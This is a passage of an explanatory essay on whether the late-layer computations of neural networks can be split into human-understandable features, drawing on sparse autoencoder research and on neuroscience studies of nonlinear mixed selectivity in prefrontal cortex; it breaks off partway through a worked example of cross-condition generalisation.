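# Can the Late-Layer Computations of Neural Networks Be Decomposed into Features People Understand?

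## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. The numbers that govern those operations, called weights, are learned from examples rather than written by hand. An engineer can therefore look up every weight in a network and still not know what they do. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

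One common way to explain a neural network's computation is to split its internal activity into features that each mean something to a person, such as "this text is in French", and describe the computation in terms of those features. Neuroscience gives a reason to doubt that this works for the later layers, which are furthest from the raw input. In the brain areas that serve goals and decisions, many neurons respond to combinations of circumstances, and no single label fits them. If late layers work the same way, they may not contain features that a person can understand.

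### How a transformer computes

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each position as a "residual stream": every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. For layer number ℓ,

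$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as the previous layer left it and $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention step. Attention moves information from one word position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have written. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores give its prediction of the next token.

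An MLP neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP layer. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. In the original transformer this function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the strength of the neuron's response, and it scales a fixed vector that the layer adds to the stream.

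The stream has limited space. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

"Late layers" here means the second half of a network's layers. The final few, which prepare the output, are called output layers. They have a separate name because a unit that only raises the score of one particular word is easy to describe for reasons that have little to do with abstract thought.

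### Features as directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer while it processes one input. A list of 1,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, which is why features can be described as directions. A network represents a feature as a direction if more of that feature moves the activation further along a fixed vector. When several features are present, their contributions to the activation add together. Anyone who knows a feature's vector can estimate how much of the feature is present by taking the dot product of the vector and the activation, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

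This assumption applies only to the step from features to activation. The features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network may need many layers to work out that a remark is sarcastic and still represent the result linearly. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a weak version of the assumption, that networks represent some concepts linearly, from a strong version, that they represent all concepts linearly. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version in some models.

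A direction also doesn't need a name. Barez and colleagues require that a feature predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it, but they allow concepts that people have no natural way to describe. So a network could split neatly into directions that nobody can describe.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

In early work, researchers looked for features in individual neurons. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many are polysemantic, that is, they respond to several things that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

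Superposition is one explanation. It means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions that are rarely active together. An example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, fits three features into two dimensions. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1 at (1, 0)
- feature 2 at (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 at (−0.5, −0.87)

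Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 1. The activation is (1, 0), and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative values are interference, caused by the overlap between features. A ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the correct answer of 1, 0, 0. By symmetry, the same method works for the other two features, so two numbers can represent three features that occur one at a time.

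This readout works only when one feature is present at a time. When features 1 and 2 are both present at full strength, it gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it identifies the right pair but halves their strengths. When all three are equally present, their vectors cancel to (0, 0). The activation is also (0, 0) when no feature is present, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

If we treat each of the two numbers as a neuron, the first neuron's activation rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3. That neuron is hard to interpret on its own, even though each of the three directions has a single meaning.

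Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When five features of differing importance occurred often, a network with two dimensions represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more than two of them, with some interference. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

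These were toy networks with features that the researchers had made up. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons are not enough to prove it. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features lie at right angles, one per neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features don't overlap because their directions are still at right angles.

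### The sparse autoencoder

If features lie in overlapping directions, a researcher who wants to read them must first find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second and much simpler network that rewrites the activations of the network under study. For an activation $x$, it computes

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + c)$$

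Each $d_i$ is a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary that usually has many more entries than $x$ has dimensions. The number $f_i(x)$ says how strongly entry $i$ is active on this input, and it is never negative. The vector $b$ is a constant offset. $W$ and $c$ are the weights and constants that turn an activation into the list of strengths. All of these come out of training, which minimises the following loss, averaged over a large collection of activations:

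$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation, the penalty favors using few dictionary entries at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Without the penalty, the problem would have no unique solution, because a dictionary with more entries than dimensions can usually produce the same activation in infinitely many ways. The working assumption is that the combination with few active entries is the one that corresponds to something in the network.

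Ideally, researchers would penalise the number of active entries, but a small change in the weights usually leaves that count unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The loss penalises the sum of the strengths instead. Each $d_i$ has a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching every $d_i$ to match, without making anything sparser. The penalty also pushes strengths down even when a feature is clearly present. Some later designs drop it and keep only the $k$ strongest entries.

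Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied a dictionary with 4,096 entries most closely. They deliberately chose a weak encoder because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot use. An SAE is about as powerful as one of the network's own MLP layers.

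The copy is never perfect, and the difference is the error term, $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$. The activation exactly equals the offset, plus the dictionary entries, plus the error. Any explanation in terms of dictionary entries leaves out $e(x)$. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a linear formula can predict much of the error from the activation, so the error is more than harmless noise and contains structure that the dictionary missed. They also report that when researchers replaced true activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million entries, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

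A bigger dictionary shrinks the error, but in the limit it has one entry for every data point and explains nothing. An SAE also produces a decomposition for any activations, even ones that have no natural division into features. The signs of failure are therefore a large error, too many entries active at once, or entries that make no sense to the people who inspect them.

### What makes a feature legible

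"Makes sense" needs a stricter meaning if the question is to have an answer. A feature counts as legible here if a description short enough to read passes two tests:

1. The description predicts when the feature is active.
2. It predicts what changes in the network's behaviour when someone removes the feature. Switching off part of a network in this way is known as ablation.

The definition includes brevity because a full printout of the weights would pass both tests without helping anyone understand the network. A description can also pass either test to a greater or lesser degree.

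A feature that Bricken and colleagues labelled "Arabic script" does well on both. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers subtracted the feature from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. The only predictions that improved were of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. The feature was inactive on some Arabic text, such as some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active instead. The researchers say they picked this feature because it was easy to analyse.

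Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition but, when amplified, pushes the model towards the concept of war. Trade wars and bidding wars connect the two, but the effect would be hard to guess from the inputs alone.

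Their experiments covered thousands of SAE features and neurons in four language models. To test a description against inputs, they had a language model write some sentences that should activate the feature and some that should not, then checked whether the feature was more active on the first set. To test it against outputs, they amplified the feature and two random others, and asked a language model which of the three resulting sets of text fitted the description. Descriptions drawn from activating inputs usually scored higher on the input test and lower on the output test than descriptions drawn from outputs, often by large margins. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence were generally the best.

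The input test in that study was lenient, since a feature only had to be more active on average. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used a stricter test: at least 80% of the sentences that fit a description had to activate the feature, and at least 80% of near misses had to leave it inactive. Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two meanings differed in 70.7% of cases. For example, one feature responds to cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". A feature with two meanings can still be legible, since a short description such as "responds to cats, encourages affectionate language" covers both. But the figure is a reason not to give a feature a one-word name after a glance at the inputs that activate it.

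*SAEExplainer* (2026), for example, uses paired tests of this kind, and the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) ranks tests of a feature's effect on outputs as the most rigorous. Many such tests amplify a feature, whereas the definition above calls for removing it. Amplification can push a feature to a level that ordinary text never produces, so it shows what the feature can do, while removal comes closer to showing what the network uses it for.

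### The four-step argument

The neuroscientific term behind the doubt is nonlinear mixed selectivity, a response to a combination of variables that is not the sum of the responses to each variable alone. Interpretability researchers have often treated mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as one thing. A footnote in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives the first as the neuroscientists' name for the second. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, use "mixed selectivity" for neurons that represent several unrelated features. Sharkey and colleagues, too, cite studies of mixed selectivity as evidence that biological neurons are polysemantic. Once the two phenomena share a name, it is a short walk to the following argument:

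1. Brain areas that serve goals and decisions use nonlinear mixed codes of high dimensionality, meaning that their activity patterns occupy many independent directions.
2. No short sum of features that each mean one thing can reproduce such a code.
3. The late layers of neural networks use codes of this kind.
4. If no such sum can reproduce a code, no method can make the code legible.

It would follow that nobody can make the late layers understandable, however good the tools become. This argument is a reconstruction, not one author's text, and the following sections test its steps in turn.

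The conclusion follows from steps 2, 3 and 4 alone. Step 1 is meant to make step 3 plausible, through an analogy between brain areas and network layers that are both far from the senses and close to a decision. Step 2 is a claim about what sums of features can express, so both mathematics and experiments are relevant to it. Step 4 is by far the most ambitious because it covers every method, including ones that nobody has invented, so a poor result from an SAE cannot establish it.

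The shared name is open to challenge. Shi and colleagues distinguish mixed selectivity from superposition. The proposed benefit of mixed selectivity lies in how many dimensions a population's activity occupies across the conditions of a task, while superposition concerns how many features a decoder can recover from a layer of fixed width. A neuron could respond to many things for either reason, and how well people can interpret it may depend on which reason applies.

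## Neurons that respond to combinations of variables

The four-step argument starts from the claim that brain areas serving goals and decisions use high-dimensional, nonlinear mixed codes. Most of the evidence comes from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is critical for flexible behaviour. Researchers train an animal on a task, insert fine electrodes into the region and count how often neurons fire in each situation the task presents. The results often look chaotic. One neuron may respond to a picture under one rule but not another, while its neighbour responds in a completely different way.

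### Three kinds of selectivity

*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) classifies neurons by their responses to statistically independent variables, whose values give no information about each other. For example, a task might independently vary the picture on a screen and the rule the animal must follow.

- A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one of the two, for example the picture.
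- A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to both, and its firing rate is a weighted sum of a part for the picture and a part for the rule.
- A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity responds to both, but no such sum reproduces its firing rate.

The test for the third kind is the interaction term of an analysis of variance. Let $r(a,b)$ be a neuron's average firing rate when two variables $a$ and $b$ each take the value 0 or 1. If the two parts simply add, switching $a$ from 0 to 1 changes the rate by the same amount whatever $b$ is. The interaction measures any departure from that:

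$$I = [r(1,1) - r(0,1)] - [r(1,0) - r(0,0)]$$

A neuron might fire at 2 spikes per second when both variables are 0, 5 when only $a$ is 1, 7 when only $b$ is 1, and 10 when both are 1. Changing $a$ from 0 to 1 then adds 3 whether $b$ is 0 or 1, so the interaction is zero and the mixing is linear. If the last rate were 20 instead, changing $a$ would add 3 when $b$ is 0 and 13 when $b$ is 1, so the interaction would be 10 and the mixing would be nonlinear.

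Firing rates vary from trial to trial, so a measured interaction is almost never exactly zero. The analysis of variance compares the interaction with the noise. Their ratio, known as F, averages about 1 when there is no true interaction. Researchers commonly count a neuron as nonlinear if chance alone would produce a ratio that large less than 5% of the time, so about one in 20 neurons with no true interaction will pass the test.

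Whether a neuron is labeled mixed or pure also depends on which variables the researcher chose. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It can be described as having linear mixed selectivity for the two kinds of praise or pure selectivity for praise in general. Similarly, a neuron that fires when a fruit matches a remembered smell can be described as having nonlinear mixed selectivity for fruit and smell or pure selectivity for "match".

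### What a third neuron adds

A population of three neurons illustrates why such neurons might be useful to a brain. Neuron 1 encodes $a$, neuron 2 encodes $b$, and neuron 3 fires at strength $k$ when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true.

| $a$ | $b$ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $k$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $k$ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

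Neuron 3 has an interaction of $-2k$. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the three neurons' responses and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. A single downstream neuron could do this. There are 16 ways to sort four conditions into yes and no.

With neurons 1 and 2 alone, a linear readout can make 14 of the 16 sortings. The two it cannot make are yes when exactly one variable is true, and yes when both or neither are true. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $\theta$, the first sorting requires the readout to output yes when only $a$ is true and when only $b$ is true, so $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$, which gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. The readout must output no when neither is true, so $\theta$ cannot be negative, and $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$. Then $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, so the readout also outputs yes when both are true, where it should output no. The same reasoning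 with the signs reversed rules out the other sorting.

With neuron 3, all 16 sortings are possible. Suppose the readout should give the value $t_{ab}$ in each condition, say 1 for yes and −1 for no, with a threshold of zero. It needs a constant $w_0 = t_{00}$ and the weights

$$w_3 = \frac{t_{10} + t_{01} - t_{00} - t_{11}}{2k}, \qquad w_1 = t_{10} - t_{00} - k w_3, \qquad w_2 = t_{01} - t_{00} - k w_3$$

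These exist for any choice of targets as long as $k$ is not zero. Adding neuron 3 moves the four conditions from a plane to the corners of a tetrahedron, so the dimensionality rises from two to three.

Tye and colleagues describe a natural task of this kind. A mouse smells banana or strawberry on a companion's breath, then finds both fruits and prefers the one that the companion has evidently eaten and survived. The preference depends on whether the smell and the fruit match, not on either alone, which makes this the "both or neither" sorting.

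The advantage grows quickly with the number of variables. With three binary variables and only pure neurons, a linear readout can make 104 of the 256 possible sortings. With four, it can make 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3%. But noise reduces the advantage. To detect when exactly one variable is true, the readout above needs a weight of $2/k$ on neuron 3. If $k$ is 0.01, the weight is 200, which also multiplies any noise in the neuron by 200. A weak interaction may therefore be of little use to the brain, even if an experimenter can detect it with enough data.

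### The monkeys that remembered two objects

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues looked for this kind of code in recordings from two monkeys. On each trial, the monkey saw two objects one after the other, with a delay after each, and then took one of two memory tests. In the recognition test, it watched another sequence of objects and released a bar if that sequence matched the first. In the recall test, it saw three objects and had to look at the two it had seen earlier, in their original order. The tests came in blocks of 100 to 150 trials.

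The first object was one of four, the second was one of the remaining three, and there were two kinds of test, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. The researchers analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex during the period before the test. Most responded to at least one of the three variables, and a large proportion showed nonlinear mixing. One neuron responded mainly when the second object was A or D, but only in recall blocks and only when the first object was C.

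The researchers tested whether such a population could still carry information about a variable if no single neuron preferred particular values of it. They took one variable at a time and added noise to each neuron's responses until its average response was the same for every value of that variable. The differences between individual conditions remained. A decoder could still recover the kind of test, the first object and the second object with above-chance accuracy. For the kind of test, accuracy began at chance and rose as the monkey had more objects to remember.

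The three-neuron example shows how this can happen. Neuron 3 fires at an average of $k/2$ whether $a$ is true or false, so by the usual test it is not selective for $a$. Neuron 2 is not selective for $a$ either. But together they determine $a$, because neuron 2 encodes $b$ and neuron 3 encodes whether exactly one variable is true.

To estimate dimensionality, the team counted sortings. The 24 conditions allow $2^{24}$ of them, nearly 17 million. The researchers estimated how many of these a linear readout could make, testing each readout on trials that they had not used to train it, so that lucky noise would not count. They then took the dimensionality to be

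$$d = \log_2 N_c$$

where $N_c$ is the number of sortings that worked. On this scale the readout's constant counts as an extra dimension, so the most that 24 conditions allow is 24. The recorded code came close to that limit. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same level of noise stayed below 8.

The estimate for large populations relies partly on artificial data. The researchers had not recorded all the neurons at once, so they combined trials from different sessions. They also created extra neurons by relabelling the objects, for example by assigning a real neuron's response to object A to trials with object B. They checked that the relabelling did not itself add dimensions. The task had only 24 conditions, so the experiment could not detect more than 24 dimensions, even if the neurons could support more.

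Only the recall test, which has 12 conditions, produced enough errors to analyse, and only for 121 of the neurons. Dimensionality was close to the maximum of 12 when the monkeys answered correctly and dropped significantly when they made errors. A decoder could still identify both objects as accurately on error trials as on correct ones, so the neurons still encoded the objects, but their responses to combinations had weakened.

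The researchers then subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response and found that correct trials still had higher dimensionality than errors. When they subtracted the nonlinear part instead, the difference became negligible. They also ruled out a change in average firing rate and a difference in the number of trials as explanations. This is good evidence that nonlinear mixing accompanies correct performance, but weaker evidence that mixing causes it, because nobody altered the mixing to see whether the monkeys would err. A lapse of attention could plausibly disturb both the mixing and the performance.

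### The case for mixing

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, build on these findings to argue that neurons take part in many tasks. Training a monkey on one demanding task engages around 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. If each neuron served only one task, the monkey would run out of prefrontal cortex after two or three tasks.

Mixing also makes new tasks easier to learn. If a population already separates every relevant combination, the brain can learn a new rule by adjusting the weights of a readout without changing the population. The neurons must be diverse as well as nonlinear, because a thousand copies of neuron 3 would add no more dimensions than one.

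The gain depends on how many values the variables take. Two variables with ten values each have 100 combinations. With enough neurons, a nonlinear code can give each combination its own dimension, while pure neurons span at most 19 dimensions, counting the constant. Fusi and colleagues don't think more dimensions are always better. For a task that depends on one variable, neurons that carry only that variable work best, and the brain must discard irrelevant detail to treat different views of one object alike.

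The claim in their review that a mixed neuron's activity "doesn't mean anything by itself" sounds fatal to interpretability, but it is too strong as a general rule. It fairly describes the difficulty experimenters face with many recorded neurons. Neuron 3, however, mixes nonlinearly and still has a meaning that is short to write down, "exactly one of the two is true".

Full mixing also becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. Twenty binary variables have over a million combinations, and a code with a dimension for each combination would need at least that many neurons. Tye and colleagues point out that real tasks seldom require this. If one task uses ten of the variables and another task uses the other ten, 1,024 neurons for each task would be enough, or 2,048 in all. The brain would have to select which variables to mix at a given moment, and they propose that rhythmic activity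 and chemical signals help it do so. So even the leading proponents of mixed selectivity think the brain mixes some variables and keeps others apart.

*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) gives a different reason for neurons to mix variables. In its theoretical analysis, mixed codes transmit information more reliably and efficiently even if nothing downstream relies on a linear readout. If so, mixing should be common throughout the brain, including for variables that no decision needs to combine, and mixed selectivity would be weaker evidence of abstract thought.

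### How common the mixing is

Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, found much less of it. Two monkeys saw a square at one location, remembered it for three seconds, and saw a second square. The monkey kept its gaze still if the locations matched and looked at the second square if they differed. The researchers asked whether a neuron's location preference changed between the first square and a matching second one.

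It did so for 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 neurons (4.4%) in the parietal cortex, which lies further back and is active in many of the same tasks. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would flag about 20 of the prefrontal neurons and 33 of the parietal ones, so only the prefrontal count shows a real excess, and it is small. The average F ratios, 1.04 and 0.88, are also close to what we would expect without any interaction. A separate comparison, between the first square and the delay after it, gave somewhat higher shares of 11.5% for prefrontal neurons and 5.7% for parietal ones.

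Mixing also did not weaken when the monkeys made mistakes. The average F ratio for the interaction in prefrontal neurons was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on errors. Dang and colleagues caution that mixing was so low to begin with that a decline might not have shown, and that they had fewer error trials to analyse. However, the prefrontal ratio rose from 0.99 to 1.15 over a session, as the monkeys learned where squares were likely to appear, which favours the idea that mixing supports flexible behaviour.

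The two experiments don't directly contradict each other. The object task had three variables and 24 conditions, and required the monkeys to track identity, order and the kind of test. The location task gave the neurons less to combine. Dang and colleagues also counted neurons that individually passed a statistical test, while Rigotti and colleagues measured what a whole population could support, and many small interactions can add up to a usable dimension. Still, a monkey can evidently perform a working-memory task with very little nonlinear mixing of the variables the experimenters measured.

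Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, warn that some neurons may appear pure only because they haven't been tested on enough variables. Their review collects many cases of mixing in the parietal cortex of rodents and monkeys. It also describes a partial exception in a paralysed patient with implanted electrodes. When the patient imagined or attempted movements, separate groups of neurons represented the hand and the shoulder. Within each group, neurons mixed information about the side of the body and about whether the patient was imagining or attempting the movement.

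Other recordings show that a population can have mixed selectivity and still contain directions with a simple meaning. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from two monkeys trained on three tasks involving attention or memory. In the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps direct gaze and attention, some patterns of activity indicated which task the monkey was doing, independently of where the stimulus was. Another pattern reflected a nonlinear combination of task and stimulus position.

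The mouse study *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions* (2023) is the closest of these to the three-neuron example. Mice had to combine something they remembered with something they saw to decide whether to turn left or right. Some neurons each responded to just one combination of memory and sight, and a fairly small number of them accurately represented the direction of the reward. Their responses are nonlinear, and each neuron has an obvious description. They were spread in a graded way across the back of the cortex, including visual areas, rather than confined to a decision centre.

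Most of the monkeys' prefrontal neurons were active in many of the 24 conditions, so Rigotti and colleagues ruled out that their high dimensionality came from neurons that each respond to only one.

Evidence from healthy people is necessarily coarser. Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, scanned 13 adults as they looked at pictures from eight categories, such as faces, cats and chairs. In one task, participants pressed a button when a picture belonged to the wrong category. In the other, they pressed it when the same picture appeared twice in a row. Taylor and Xu discarded the blocks that called for a button press, so the pictures they analysed did not differ between tasks.

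They found moderate but statistically significant nonlinear mixing of task and category in two sets of visual areas. In the ventral areas, on the underside of the brain, changing the task shifted or rotated the whole pattern but kept the relative similarities between categories intact. In the dorsal areas, towards the top, it changed those similarities. fMRI measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue, here 1.5 mm wide, each containing a great many neurons. It can show that mixing exists and that similar neurons cluster together, but not what share of neurons mix. Taylor and Xu analysed only visual and parietal areas, so their result extends mixed selectivity to people but doesn't test the frontal areas that step 1 is mainly about.

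### Frontal neurons that fall into categories

A more direct challenge comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area just above the eyes that is important for decisions about value. Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, trained rats on a task that combined a perceptual judgement with a choice about reward. They grouped neurons by their responses, without specifying which variables to look for. They found several distinct groups, each matching one variable in a mathematical model of how the rats chose. If neurons mixed variables at random, there should have been no distinct groups. The team's earlier preprint, *Categorical representations of decision-variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (2017), lists reward size, decision confidence and integrated value among these variables.

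Anatomical evidence gave some independent support. The researchers used engineered viruses to identify neurons that send signals to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps update the value of a choice. These neurons carried a single variable, integrated value. They became more active when the expected reward was low, according to Medical Xpress' *Key mystery about how the brain produces cognition is finally understood* (2019). Adam Kepecs, who led the work, described what earlier studies of the area had found as "a mess".

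Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in monkeys making economic choices. In *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, they developed an algorithm to distinguish discrete groups of neurons from random mixtures, and found that the neurons fell into categories, including one for the value of individual offers. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards at time of choice*, which analysed another set of recordings from rats, also reports five distinct groups. But signals about choice and reward appeared in all five, so neurons can form groups without each group encoding a single variable.

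Whether a neuron appears to fit a simple category or to mix variables nonlinearly can depend on the variables used to describe it. In standard models of choice, for example, an animal's confidence rises with the ease of the decision when it chose correctly and falls with ease when it chose wrongly. An analysis of variance with ease and correctness as its variables would therefore find a strong interaction in a neuron that carries confidence. That analysis would classify the neuron as nonlinear mixed, but one that used confidence as a variable would classify it as pure. Some of the apparent disorder in frontal cortex may arise because researchers describe neurons with the variables they control in experiments, while the brain uses variables it has computed from them.

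It's not obvious how far this can be taken. If researchers can invent a new variable for every neuron that seems to respond to a combination, they can make any code look as if each neuron represents a single variable. Hirokawa and colleagues avoided this by taking their variables from a model of the rats' behaviour. They propose that frontal neurons form a "sparse and overcomplete representation of features", the same kind of representation that an SAE assumes.

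### How much of step 1 holds

Nonlinear mixing in frontal cortex is well established. In at least one demanding task, it brought the neural code close to the highest dimensionality the experiment could detect, and the code lost dimensions when the monkeys made mistakes. But step 1 goes too far as a general claim about how areas for goals and decisions work. In the location task, over 90% of prefrontal neurons showed no significant interaction, and neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex formed groups that matched single decision variables.

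The step is also weak because high dimensionality may not set these areas apart. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* compares regions across the cortex and finds distinct categories of neurons only in a few primary sensory areas. This supports the sceptics, since it makes the distinct groups in orbitofrontal cortex look like an exception. Dimensionality was also higher in cognitive regions. But the number of sortings a linear readout can make, which is the measure used to argue for mixing, was near its maximum in every region. If early sensory areas score about as well as frontal ones, a high score can't be what distinguishes late stages of processing from early ones.

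Even a brain that fitted step 1 perfectly would be an uncertain guide to artificial networks. Tye and colleagues argue that near-maximal dimensionality is most useful when the task a population of neurons will have to support isn't known in advance. Backpropagation, the standard training method for artificial networks, gives each unit its own error signal, so a network can develop only the few combinations its task requires. A language model has many tasks to support and may therefore need many combinations, but this has to be measured in language models rather than inferred from monkeys.

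## How a high-dimensional code can still be abstract

The neurons that Rigotti and colleagues recorded could support almost any sorting of their task's 24 conditions. This is useful to an animal, but it could make the code hard to describe, because a code that keeps every combination of task variables apart might need a separate description for each one. Whether it does depends on how the activity patterns are arranged, and that arrangement can be very different in two codes with the same number of dimensions.

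### The price of keeping every condition apart

If a population of neurons responds to each condition with its own random pattern, then with enough neurons a linear readout can separate any group of conditions from the rest. But the patterns for "picture A under rule 1" and "picture A under rule 2" are no more alike than any other two, so a readout trained to recognise picture A under rule 1 performs at chance under rule 2. If the neurons instead have pure selectivity, with each responding to only one variable, a readout of the picture works under both rules, but no linear readout can detect whether exactly one of two variables is true.

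Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) named this tension in *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization-discrimination trade-off*. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population coding*, explain that a population must respond differently to different stimuli but consistently to noisy versions of the same stimulus. Nonlinear mixing can balance the two demands well if the responses are also sparse.

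Coping with noise is only a modest form of generalisation. A person who labels a direction "picture A" expects the label to hold in situations that nobody has checked. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines an abstract code by this broader kind of generalisation. A population of neurons represents a variable abstractly if a linear readout of the variable, trained in some conditions, also works in others.

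### Three measures of a code's geometry

Bernardi and colleagues ran an experiment with eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Each division is a variable that neurons might encode, whether or not it has a name.

Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of a linear readout over all 35 divisions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The researchers train each readout on some trials from every condition and test it on other trials from the same conditions. The measure is high when a readout can tell apart almost any two groups of conditions.

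Cross-condition generalisation performance, or CCGP, is the accuracy of a readout on conditions left out of its training. For each division, the researchers train on three of the four conditions on each side, test on the two left out, and average the accuracy over all 16 ways to choose those two. They call a variable abstract if its CCGP is significantly higher than it would be if the conditions lay at random positions. A CCGP well below 0.5 means that the readout usually assigns the left-out conditions to the wrong side.

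The parallelism score needs no trained readout. The researchers pair each condition on one side of a division with a condition on the other side, draw the vector between the two average activity patterns and scale it to length one. This gives four vectors, $v_1$ to $v_4$. The score is the average cosine of the angles between them, for whichever of the 24 possible pairings makes it largest:

$$\mathrm{PS} = \max_{\text{pairings}} \; \frac{1}{6} \sum_{i<j} v_i \cdot v_j$$

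A score of 1 means that switching the variable always moves the activity in the same direction. In a large population with random patterns, the score is close to 0. A high score usually goes with a high CCGP but does not guarantee it, because the score does not measure noise or the distances between conditions.

### Training where b is 0 and testing where b is 1

In the three-neuron population from the previous section, neurons 1 and 2 encode $a$ and $b$, and neuron 3 fires at strength $k$ when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true. A linear readout can make all 16 sortings for any $k$ above zero, but whether the code is also abstract depends on $k$.

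Suppose we train a readout of $a$ using only the two conditions in which $b$ is 0. Their activity patterns are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, $k$). The natural readout direction is the vector from one to the other, (1, 0, $k$), with the threshold halfway between them:

$$\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1,0,k)\cdot(1,0,k) = \frac{1+k^2}{2}$$

We then test it on the two conditions in which $b$ is 1:

$$a=0:\; (0,1,k)\cdot(1,0,k) = k^2 \qquad\qquad a=1:\; (1,1,0)\cdot(1,0,k) = 1$$

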